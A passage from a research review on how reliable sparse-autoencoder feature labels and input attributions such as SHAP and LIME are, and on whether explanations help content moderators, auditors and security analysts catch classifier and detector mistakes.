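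Chanin and colleagues found a real case in a feature for words starting with "s". It was a good detector overall, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A narrower feature for the word "short" was active instead, and ablating it did by far the most damage to the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Ablating it had little effect once they had removed the part that pointed in the "starts with s" direction, so the narrower feature was representing the first letter in place of the general one.

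"A is for Absorption" found feature absorption in every SAE it tested, several hundred in all. Absorption occurs when a narrower feature fires in place of a general one, and it was more common in SAEs that had more features or allowed fewer to be active at once. The paper describes its count as an underestimate because it includes only cases where one absorbing feature clearly dominates. The tests used spelling, where the right answers are known, and the rates may be different for insults. But the cause of absorption applies to any concept that has narrower cases within it.

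Changing how many features can be active at once mostly trades precision against recall. The first-letter features had high precision and low recall when few features could be active, and low precision and high recall when many could. No SAE matched the accuracy of an ordinary probe trained on the same activations.

### Good labels for untrained models

A label can be accurate and still reveal nothing about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. They then had a language model label a sample of the features. To score the labels, they marked words in passages, sometimes where the feature was active and sometimes elsewhere, and asked a language model which marks fit the label.

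In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. In a control where a trained model received random numbers in place of its words, the scores fell almost to chance.

The likely reason is that even a random network passes on some information about which word it received, and a feature that is active on a single word is easy to label correctly. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random ones they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues argue only that high average label scores don't prove that SAEs have learned something from a trained model. If an auditor finds a moderation feature with the well-supported label "the word 'mosque'", it is not yet evidence of bias, because the feature might have existed before the classifier saw any training data.

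Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact but kept part of the SAE at or near its random starting values. These partly random SAEs had label scores of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of making precise changes to the model's output, they scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. The partly random SAEs could still learn something, since only some of their weights were restricted, but the usual scores barely differed between the two kinds of SAE.

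They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Each of the four kinds of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common ones. If real models are similar, an SAE could reproduce activations well and still have no feature for a rare trigger.

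### A second run gives different features

SAE training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and the same data, and counted two features as shared if they pointed in nearly the same direction. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared. In a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and even across nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

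Some of the features found in only one run had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and had a label score of 0.87, but the other run had no similar feature. A list of features is therefore an incomplete record of what a model represents. If the list has no feature for insults about disabled people, the model may still detect them, and another auditor's SAE may include the missing feature.

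Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give some reason to worry less. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and found that on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the features that almost never reappeared damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The labels of these unstable features were mostly about spelling and punctuation, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% of the labels for stable features. An auditor who trains several SAEs and keeps only the features that recur will therefore lose some real patterns, but mostly minor ones.

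### Whether the model uses the feature

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares each feature's direction with the weights that language models use to choose the next word. The comparison shows which words the feature makes more likely, without running any text through the model. A feature passed the test if its top ten words were similar in spelling and meaning and its influence was concentrated on a few words.

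In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features passed Liu and Deng's test. The exact share depends on where they set their thresholds, and a feature that fails may still have a clear meaning. But the test predicted causal effects. Ablating features that passed changed the model's raw score for the predicted word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Ablating comparison features with a similar overall strength changed it by 0.02 to 0.13.

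Other features mainly affected attention, which determines which earlier words a model draws on. A feature labelled "quotation marks", for example, might change which words the model uses without favouring any particular output. Similarly, a feature that responds to a backdoor's trigger does not necessarily control the behaviour that follows. Auditors would need to adapt Liu and Deng's test for a moderation classifier, which produces a score instead of a next word.

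Ablation can also mislead an auditor who uses it to test a feature's name. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* examines language models in which a few numbers in the activations are so much larger than the rest that a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variation. Suppose this large part of an activation is (10, 0). An SAE can reproduce it with one feature that contributes (10, 0), or with two that contribute (5, 3) and (5, −3). If an auditor ablates the first of the pair, the model receives (5, −3), with a −3 where there should be a zero. In the four models where this was measured, errors like this −3 were enough to cause 88–100% of the damage from ablating the most important features.

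Removing one of these features does damage that makes it look important, but most of the damage comes from breaking up a pair that happened to cancel out. Another run might use (6, 1) and (4, −1) instead. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more overall, because the problem affects only about 1% of features. But those features are at the top of the list, where an auditor would start reading. The two Gemma 2 models did not have the problem. The rankings were based on next-word prediction, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a moderation classifier.

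### What filtering and better training can fix

People who build these tools can reply that nobody has to use the worst labels. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features, varied greatly in reliability. They had a language model check whether each feature's examples shared a clear pattern and whether the label was specific and supported by the examples. They kept only the labels that did well.

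Filtering of this kind probably removes many bad labels. It also tends to favour features that recur, since Gerasimov and colleagues found 4.5 times as many perfect label scores among stable features as among unstable ones. Filtering does much less to ensure good recall. Tian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between label score and sensitivity, and all 82 features with low sensitivity had passed a strict filter. A filter would also keep many of the labels from Heap and colleagues' random networks.

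Harder negative examples test recall more directly. In the "slurs" example, if half of the 100 inactive comments contained a slur, the label would cause the language model to misclassify those 50, and the score would fall from 0.80 to 0.55. The tester has to find these comments without relying on the feature itself, perhaps by using a word list or by looking for comments that activate a similar feature. The second method might also expose absorption. A low score only shows that a label is bad, so someone still has to write a better one or discard the feature.

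Better training has the clearest evidence, at least for repeatability. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs and built a new SAE from the most stable ones, and it reproduced activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding the problem features from the ranking worked nearly as well and required no retraining.

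The effect on labels was less consistent. Removing the dominant direction raised label scores for the top features in six of the eight models tested and lowered them in the other two. In one of the six, the score rose from 0.55 to 0.73; in another, it rose only slightly. These scores came from tests against random inactive passages, which are poor at revealing missed cases.

Making SAEs larger can reduce their features' sensitivity, or recall. In the Gemma 2 2B SAEs, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Sensitivity also fell as size increased in all seven smaller SAE designs that Tian and colleagues tested, including one designed to avoid the problems of larger SAEs.

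Even real improvements in SAEs may be hard to recognise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, and found two of its measures too unreliable to use. The others varied more between repeated runs on the same SAE than researchers had assumed. Even the most reliable measure did not distinguish well between variants of the same design, so a slightly higher benchmark score gives an auditor little reason to trust a new SAE's labels more.

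## Do explanations help moderators notice a model's mistakes?

Explanations have made moderators faster more often than they have made them more accurate. In the experiment that tested most directly whether people catch a classifier's mistakes, highlighting the words behind each decision made no measurable difference. Written explanations have helped more with subtle posts, mainly when they were correct. The label on an internal feature is also an explanation that can be wrong, so these studies give some idea of how auditors might react to such labels.

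### How a test can hide over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, such as when a moderator approves a wrongful removal because a classifier recommended it. An explanation could prevent this by revealing that the recommendation was made for a bad reason. It could also make the problem worse, because a recommendation with a reason may look more convincing.

A test can easily miss that harm. Suppose a classifier makes yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 of 1,000 comments right. An explanation makes people agree with it 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 90 correct answers on the first 900 comments and lose 10 on the other 100, so their accuracy rises by 8 points even though they now catch fewer of the classifier's mistakes. In general, if the classifier is right on a share m of the comments and the explanation raises agreement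 by d everywhere, accuracy changes by

(2m − 1) × d.

This is zero when m, the share of comments the classifier gets wrong, is one half. People then can't become more accurate just by agreeing with the classifier more, so any improvement has to come from telling its mistakes apart from its correct decisions.

### Highlighted words

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, designed their experiment around this problem. The "features" in their title are words in the comment, not patterns inside the model. They split 96 Wikipedia comments into two sets of 48 and had 54 people rate each comment. Another 480 crowdworkers each read one set and guessed what share of the raters had called each comment toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more.

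The classifier chose the right quarter for 86% of ordinary comments. The researchers picked comments so that it would be right only half the time, but by the new ratings it was right on 37.5% of them. They warned participants that it was "not entirely reliable".

Each of the six groups had 80 people. "Full" highlights marked all the text that the classifier treated as toxic, and "partial" highlights marked only the most toxic passage. "Keyword" highlights came from a separate, much simpler model that gives each word a fixed weight regardless of context.

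| What participants saw | Accuracy | Agreement with classifier | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction, full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
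| Prediction, partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction, keyword highlights | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

Seeing the prediction made people agree with the classifier about 10 points more often. They became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Adding highlights did not change their agreement or accuracy. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in accuracy, so it could have missed a small benefit, but there was no sign of one with any of the three kinds of highlight.

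Highlights did change which mistakes people made. When participants saw no prediction, highlights raised the share of toxic comments they missed from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the share of harmless comments they flagged. The classifier highlights little or nothing in a comment it classifies as harmless, and participants probably paid less attention to text without highlights. When participants saw a prediction, highlights made them somewhat more willing to disagree with a toxic label and less willing to disagree with a harmless one. Highlights of this kind are therefore least useful to a moderator looking for abuse that the classifier missed.

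The keyword highlights did not necessarily reflect the classifier's reasons, yet people did about as well with them as with the other highlights. They may have used the highlights to find rude words quickly, without learning much about the classifier. This would also fit the timings, since seeing a prediction slowed people down by 1.7 seconds per comment and adding highlights removed the delay.

The task was harder than ordinary moderation in one respect, because participants had to guess how many people would object to a comment. Carton and colleagues suggest that this was the main difficulty, since finding the offensive words was easy. Highlights could not help participants guess how many people would object.

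### Written explanations of subtle posts

A written explanation can describe an insult that no single word reveals. *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that named the group a post targeted and the stereotype it implied. For a post telling someone to let "one of the boys" carry a heavy object, the explanation was that the post implied women are physically weak. Each of 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts, choosing among four actions that ranged from allowing the post to blocking it. Ten posts were easy to judge, ten were subtly toxic, and ten were harmless but looked toxic.

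Explanations written by experts raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts from 44.1% to 51.3%, and on the harmless posts that looked toxic from 56.0% to 63.7%. Explanations written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts to 46.5% but lowered it on the harmless ones to 53.9%. Overall accuracy was 61.8% both with GPT-3.5's explanations and with none.

The experts' explanations were always correct and more or less revealed the answer, so people could have improved just by believing them. But people didn't always believe the explanations. When scored only on whether they judged a post toxic or harmless, they were right on 64.1% of the subtly toxic posts.

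GPT-3.5's explanations were correct for only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. One post joked that people from Alabama marry their relatives, and GPT-3.5 explained it as a joke about two unrelated websites. People's answers on that post were correct 55.4% of the time without an explanation and 39.8% with this one. On a post about a transgender person, where GPT-3.5 identified the prejudice, the share of correct answers rose from 39.7% to 60.2%. Zhang and colleagues note that the later GPT-4 was right on 80% of the subtly toxic posts, and current models would probably do better. Better models would give people fewer wrong explanations, but people might still not notice the remaining ones.

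The explanations also took time. The median judgment rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15.

### Professional moderators

Crowdworkers may be easy to mislead because they don't know the rules well. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), Calabrese, Neves and colleagues studied 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 posts. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with a general statement of the rule they supposedly broke, and a third with tagged phrases. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

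The tags saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18.14 seconds. The general statements saved no time. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had read those statements only when in doubt, and 12% had ignored them. With the tags, nine moderators became significantly faster, thirteen did not change, and three became slower. The three who became slower had all started with the tagged posts, before they were used to the material.

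The researchers deliberately made some explanations wrong. In each set of 800 posts, 80 broke no rule but came with an explanation suggesting that they did. Another 80 broke a rule, but the explanation gave the wrong reason. Accuracy did not change significantly on either group. The harmless posts are the better test of over-reliance, because a moderator who believed a wrong reason for removing a hateful post would still remove it. The 25 moderators made 2,000 judgments of harmless posts with misleading explanations, enough to detect a large effect.

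This is the best evidence that people who know the rules can resist a bad explanation. The setting was fairly favourable, since 80% of the posts had correct explanations taken from a hand-labelled dataset, whereas the best model then available for producing such tags had an F1 score of only 53%. Calabrese and colleagues also measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels, which may sometimes be wrong where the professionals are right.

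### When the explanation is wrong

An AI's answer and its explanation can each be right or wrong. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, compared all four combinations by asking 136 people to identify birds in photographs. For each of twelve birds, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and explanation, and then answered again. The AI misidentified six of the birds. Half of the explanations for its right answers were incorrect, as were half of those for its wrong answers. An explanation counted as correct if it fitted the species the AI had named, even when that was the wrong species.

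Incorrect explanations lowered the accuracy of people who knew little about birds. When the explanations were written descriptions, accuracy was 48.8% with correct explanations and 42.9% with incorrect ones. When they were pictures of similar birds, it was 49.3% and 36.7%. *Don't Be Fooled*, a study of 160 people, also reports a "misinformation effect" from incorrect explanations.

The bird experts were more accurate with the AI than they or the AI were alone, but explanations could mislead them too. They scored 0.57 on a measure of how often they rightly kept their own answer when the AI was wrong if the pictures did not fit the AI's answer, but only 0.29 if the pictures did fit. Three pictures of the same wrong species made the wrong answer more believable, while a mismatched set helped them notice the mistake. Written descriptions did not have this effect.

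Something similar could happen in moderation. Suppose a classifier removes a comment that quotes an insult in order to condemn it, and highlights the insult. The highlight may accurately show what the classifier responded to, but it also makes the removal look justified, so a hurried moderator might approve it. A less accurate highlight, on a harmless word, would make the mistake easier to notice.

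### Arguments and evidence in place of a recommendation

People may be less likely to follow an AI's mistakes if it doesn't recommend an answer. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 members of the public in Germany to report illegal posts and choose which law each one broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI help. Each person in the first two groups judged one illegal post on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong.

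When the AI was wrong, 46% of the people who saw a single suggestion chose the right law, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When it was right, the figures were 86.7% and 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments helped most when the AI's wrong answer was close to the right one. People who saw both sides took longer (a median of 236 seconds against 204 when the AI was right) and did not write better reasons for their reports.

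These figures also show how much the choice of test cases matters. If the AI is right a share m of the time, the single suggestion gives higher overall accuracy only when

86.7m + 46(1 − m) > 82m + 74(1 − m),

which requires m to be above about 0.86. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the single suggestion would come out ahead by 84.7% to 81.6%. A researcher who tested only overall accuracy with such an AI would recommend the format that leaves people much worse at catching its mistakes.

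*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a related result for fact-checking. Showing people only the evidence a model had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the model judged correctly, and had no significant effect on claims it got wrong. Some fuller kinds of assistance helped more when the model was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve overall accuracy.

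A full explanation can help people catch mistakes in some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They got 48.5% right when they saw only the model's answer and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. With the explanation, they accepted 89.2% of the model's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. Explanations may have worked so well because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument.

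### Rules for when to trust a classifier

An auditor has to judge where a classifier is reliable, which is a different task from checking one decision. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) studied a task closer to the auditor's in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. They recruited 240 crowdworkers to write rules of the form "if a comment contains this word and the classifier calls it toxic, report it". Each wrote at least ten rules in about 10 minutes. Half worked with Wikipedia comments like those in the training data, and half with Reddit comments, on which the classifier's F1 score dropped from about 0.8 to 0.6.

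Everyone could search the comments for a word and read the results. Some people saw the classifier's predictions, some also saw highlighted words, and some also got a list of the 15 words the classifier relied on most often. A comparison group saw nothing from the classifier and wrote rules that reported every comment containing a chosen word.

When the rules were used, a larger share of the reported comments were toxic than when the classifier was used alone. But *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* found no evidence that highlights or the word list led to better rules. People with the list wrote more rules per minute than people who saw only predictions, but on Reddit their sets of rules were less precise than those of people who saw only predictions or had no classifier.

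This probably happened because people copied words from the list without checking them carefully enough. Only six of the 15 words on the Reddit list made the classifier's reports more precise. One popular choice was a swear word that signalled toxicity fairly well on Wikipedia but often appears in harmless Reddit comments.

A list of a moderation model's most important internal features could mislead an auditor in the same way. It would show what the model relies on, but not where relying on it is a mistake. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool addresses this by ranking features by error rate. This ranking requires correct answers for many comments, which Lai and colleagues did not give their participants.

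### From one comment to a whole model

Auditors usually have correct answers to compare a model's decisions with, so they are less likely than moderators to over-rely on those decisions. But they may over-rely on an explanation of why the model made them. A moderator who believes a bad highlight gets one comment wrong, while an auditor who believes a bad feature label could misreport the cause of thousands of errors. The platform might then spend months fixing the wrong thing.

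Auditors also have far more time. If a label suggests that a model penalises quoted speech, an auditor can rewrite some comments without the quotation, or ablate the feature, and check whether the scores change. The moderators and crowdworkers in these studies had no such tools, and most spent only seconds on each post. That explanations didn't help them is therefore weak evidence that explanations wouldn't help auditors. Because auditors have more time, saving time matters less to them, although reading faster does allow a larger sample. At the Snapchat moderators' speeds, tags would let someone read about 1,710 posts in eight hours instead of 1,590.

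The tendency to overlook whatever is not highlighted probably does apply to auditors too. An auditor who works down a list of features may neglect comments that activate none of them, including comments that a feature should cover but misses. Reading a random sample of the model's errors before opening the list should help. Carton and colleagues similarly suggest that moderators could make an initial decision before seeing the classifier's output. They point out that this would reduce the time savings, but an auditor with several days has time for it.

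The results on expertise are harder to apply to auditors. The Snapchat moderators and bird experts knew the subject matter of their tasks, but an auditor may know a moderation policy very well and have little experience with sparse autoencoders. That auditor might recognise a wrongful removal but not a misleading label. They could read the passages that activate a feature before seeing its label, much as the fact-checkers saw evidence without a verdict. If their own description differs from the label, the label needs checking.

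A fair test of named internal features would need many wrong labels, just as the toxicity experiment needed many wrong predictions. Researchers could give auditors 50 features, swap the labels on 20 of them, and count how many swapped and how many genuine labels the auditors rejected. An auditor who rejected 15 of the 20 swapped labels and only 3 of the 30 genuine ones would be using the labels critically. An auditor who accepted nearly all 50 would be relying on them too much, even if most of the resulting report was true.

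## Do explanations help security analysts judge alerts and detectors?

Security analysts say explanations would help them, but there is little evidence yet that explanations make their decisions more accurate. Most available explanations are input attributions, which can change with technical settings that the analyst never sees. Attributions are more promising for finding faults in a detector, because an auditor can test whether a suspected fault is real.

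### From a log line to a decision

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its software collects records from firewalls, servers and laptops, and raises an alert when a record matches a rule or gets a high score from a machine-learning model. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes three tiers of staff. The first tier decides whether an alert is real and how serious it is, the second investigates the alerts the first passes on, and the third looks for hidden attacks and improves the detection rules. The paper cites an average of 3,832 alerts a day per SOC, of which staff ignore 62%.

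One of their examples is a record from the server host01: "Failed password for invalid user 'admin' from IP 192.168.3.45". Someone tried to log in as "admin", a user that doesn't exist on the server. LIME would highlight "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin". SHAP would give each part of the line a number, with high values for "invalid user", "admin" and the IP address.

Both explanations highlight the suspicious parts of the line, but an analyst could have found those unaided. The decision depends on facts outside the line. A single attempt might come from a badly configured script, but if the same address has tried 40 machines in the past minute, it is probably an attack. In that case the attacker may already be inside the network, because addresses beginning with 192.168 are private. Rastogi and colleagues suggest a fuller explanation that lists related attempts from the same address,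 notes that "admin" is not a valid user on host01, and mentions any matching attacks reported elsewhere.

### What analysts say they want

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, recruited 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022 and interviewed each for about an hour. Only two were security analysts, and seven were managers. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation: the features behind a decision, the model's confidence, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address in question. Between 14 and 16 of the 18 expected each kind to help. Only three had seen a real tool highlight the features behind a decision, so most were guessing.

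Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted to understand the attack. Highlighted features can help analysts check the model, but to understand the attack, participants also wanted context and practical advice, such as which addresses to block. One security engineer worried that a wrong explanation could lead someone to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

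Participants did not always find hand-written detection rules easier to understand than machine learning. One manager described staff tracking down a rule's author to ask what it meant. An auditor puzzled by an internal feature's label can't do this, because the label is usually generated by a language model from a few dozen passages.

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC staff and interviewed 24. Participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information with 60% accuracy would still save time in about 60% of cases. This ignores the cost of the other 40%. Suppose a correct explanation saves one minute and an incorrect one sends the analyst on a two-minute detour. The average saving is

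0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 minutes,

so the analyst loses 12 seconds per alert, even before counting any attack that the wrong explanation causes them to miss.

These are stated preferences, and neither the survey nor the interviews measured whether people made better decisions with the explanations they preferred. Rastogi and colleagues' "trust–explainability curve", on which trust rises with a moderate amount of detail and falls with too much, is also based on what people said in interviews, which the researchers themselves coded for trust and detail. Even if the curve is accurate, the level of detail at which analysts trust a tool most may not be the level at which they judge its alerts best.

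### Right decisions with wrong reasons

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, measured performance directly. They gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC 30 minutes to judge six real alarms from their own workplace. For each alarm, the analysts decided whether it was true or false and wrote down why.

The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%). Four of the six alarms were false, so someone who always answered "false alarm" would have scored 67%. Only 22 of the 60 right decisions (37%) came with a correct reason. The paper's abstract gives 39%, apparently because it leaves out three right decisions for which the analysts wrote no reason. The paper's case-by-case results add up to 23 correct reasons instead of 22, which barely changes the percentage.

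The results varied widely between alarms. All 12 analysts recognised that an alarm set off by a scheduled security scan was harmless, and eight gave the correct reason, which they could find by looking up the scanner in a database of the organisation's equipment. Another alarm came from software developers' traffic that a special firewall rule allowed. Eleven analysts judged it correctly, but only one could explain it. Some said afterwards that the traffic had simply felt normal.

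The grading was fairly strict. An analyst who wrote only that the security software had recognised a file as malicious got no credit, because that would be true of any such alarm. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. The time limit of about five minutes per alarm probably lowered scores too.

The study shows that a correct verdict is poor evidence that the analyst understood the cause. A trial of explanations that recorded only verdicts would not measure that understanding, and an auditor has to report causes as well as errors. The study also supports the requests for context. Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was already in the logs or the equipment database. The analysts had no help from AI, so the study doesn't show whether machine explanations would have improved their answers, but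 a tool that found this information for them might have helped more than one that highlighted words in the alert.

Few studies have tested whether explanations help security analysts judge alerts and detectors. Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents and found only one earlier study close to theirs, in which Kersten and colleagues asked four practitioners to judge alerts and choose from a list of reasons. Moosmann and colleagues also describe a study by Eriksson and Grov in which ten SOC analysts assessed explanations from SHAP and LIME. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) had earlier reviewed explainable machine learning for security in *SoK* and found user studies in only 14% of cases.

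### Explanations that accompany bad advice

A larger experiment, though not about security, suggests how an explanation might do harm. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw SHAP scores for details of the car. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

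Participants made an average of one harmful switch each, abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Judging from the reported correlation, people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the 12 cars than those who didn't, but this difference could be due to chance.

The stronger results concern attitudes. People who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it was more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more harmful switches. Among people with similar beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches. The first association was larger, so overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. But participants answered the questions about trust after the task, so some may have reported trusting the AI because they had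 already followed it.

For security, this is a reason to test for harmful reliance, but only weak evidence that it occurs. A trained analyst can check an alert against other records, while the people judging cars could not look anything up and received no feedback.

### The same file with different SHAP scores

An explanation that depends on a hidden choice can mislead even a careful reader. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that SHAP has this problem when analysts use it to explain why a detector flagged a file.

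SHAP divides a model's score among the input features, which for a malware detector are measured properties of the file. The calculation starts from the average score over some background files. It then reveals the file's features one at a time and records how much the expected score changes at each step. A feature's credit is the average change in the expected score when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders.

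The calculation needs values for the features not yet revealed. Interventional SHAP draws them at random from background files, ignoring the features already revealed. Conditional SHAP draws them only from files that match the revealed features.

Suppose a detector gives a file a score of 0.9 if its contents look random, as compressed or encrypted contents do, and 0.1 otherwise. The data also record whether the file has a digital signature, but the detector ignores this. An analyst wants to explain why an unsigned file with random-looking contents scored 0.9. If half the background files have random-looking contents, the average score is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.4 between the two features.

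Interventional SHAP gives all 0.4 to the contents, because the missing signature never changes the score. Now suppose that 80% of the unsigned background files have random-looking contents. Under conditional SHAP, learning that the file is unsigned raises the expected score to

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

If the missing signature is revealed first, it contributes 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24. If it is revealed second, it contributes zero, because the contents have already determined the score. Its credit is the average of the two, 0.12. In a different collection, where only 20% of the unsigned files have random-looking contents, the same calculation gives −0.12.

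| Method and background files | Credit to contents | Credit to missing signature |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, half with random-looking contents | 0.40 | 0 |
| Conditional, 80% of unsigned files random-looking | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Conditional, 20% of unsigned files random-looking | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Interventional, 10% with random-looking contents | 0.72 | 0 |

The detector and the file are the same in every row. An analyst shown the second row would think the missing signature made the file look more dangerous, while one shown the third row would think it made the file look safer. The last row uses background files with an average score of 0.18, as might happen if an analyst chose only harmless files, and the credit given to the contents nearly doubles.

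The conditional scores correctly describe what we can infer about the likely score from the missing signature. Interventional SHAP is better for an auditor who wants to know what the detector uses, because it gives no credit to a feature the detector ignores. However, it can combine the contents of one file with the header of another and run the detector on a file that could not exist. Mohseni and colleagues found that groups of file features were strongly related in three standard malware collections, so such mismatches are probably common.

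The researchers also tested what happens when several features carry the same information. In theory, conditional SHAP gives each of m such features 1/m of the credit, even if the detector uses only one. When they added an exact copy of each of 20 features, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit, close to the predicted half, while the detector's accuracy stayed the same. The paper describes the detector as fixed, but it also discusses how the detector's decision trees used the copies, which suggests that the researchers retrained it. In that case, the new detector may have used the copies, and the test would show only that credit spreads across duplicates.

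An auditor who reads down a ranked list of fields could overlook an important cue. If ten fields all reveal the same quirk of the training data, each might get a tenth of the credit and none might rank near the top. Adding up the credit for related fields, or removing those fields all at once, would make the cue easier to find.

Named internal features avoid part of this problem, since an auditor can read a feature's strength directly from the activation without choosing background data. But ablating a feature requires a similar choice of replacement value, and setting the feature to zero can produce an activation that the model would never normally compute.

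### Attributions based on impossible traffic

LIME has a similar problem when it is used on intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. To explain an alert, LIME makes many altered versions of the traffic record, gets the detector's score for each, and fits a simple model to the results. Some of the altered records may describe impossible traffic, such as a connection whose largest packet is smaller than its average packet.

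El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, built a version of LIME that repairs the altered records so that they obey a set of such rules. They compared it with standard LIME on 12 combinations of dataset and detector. In six of these, standard LIME gave the same top fields on every run, while the rule-following version had an average overlap between runs of only 0.575, where 1 means identical lists. With ten fields per list, two runs would share about seven.

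LIME can produce the same list every time while relying partly on how a detector scores impossible traffic, so an analyst can't infer from the repetition alone that the list is reliable. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The new version also chose the altered records differently, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not separate the effect of this change from that of the repairs.

They also checked whether the fields with high scores mattered to the detector. They replaced top-ranked fields with average values and measured how well the scores correlated with the changes in output. The correlation changed sign between the two versions of LIME in five of the 12 cases. For the neural network detectors, the average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07. SHAP's correlation barely changed, at 0.63 with its standard settings and 0.62 with the rule-following ones. Putting an average value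 into a record can also break the rules, which weakens this check.

Explanation methods often disagreed. Across all pairs of detector and explanation method, the average rank correlation was between 0.26 and 0.31, depending on the dataset. Some disagreement is expected, since different detectors may use different fields. But on one dataset, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of −0.14 when explaining the same neural network. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), a separate review with the same short title as Nadeem and colleagues', had earlier found wide disagreement between methods on security tasks. The security experts interviewed for it also found the explanations hard to use.

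The rule-following version of LIME did better than standard LIME at one task that resembles an audit. When the researchers altered fields in a record, it ranked an altered field first 15.2% of the time, compared with 6.4% for standard LIME. An investigator who checked only the top-ranked field would still usually miss the alteration. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether either version helped analysts.

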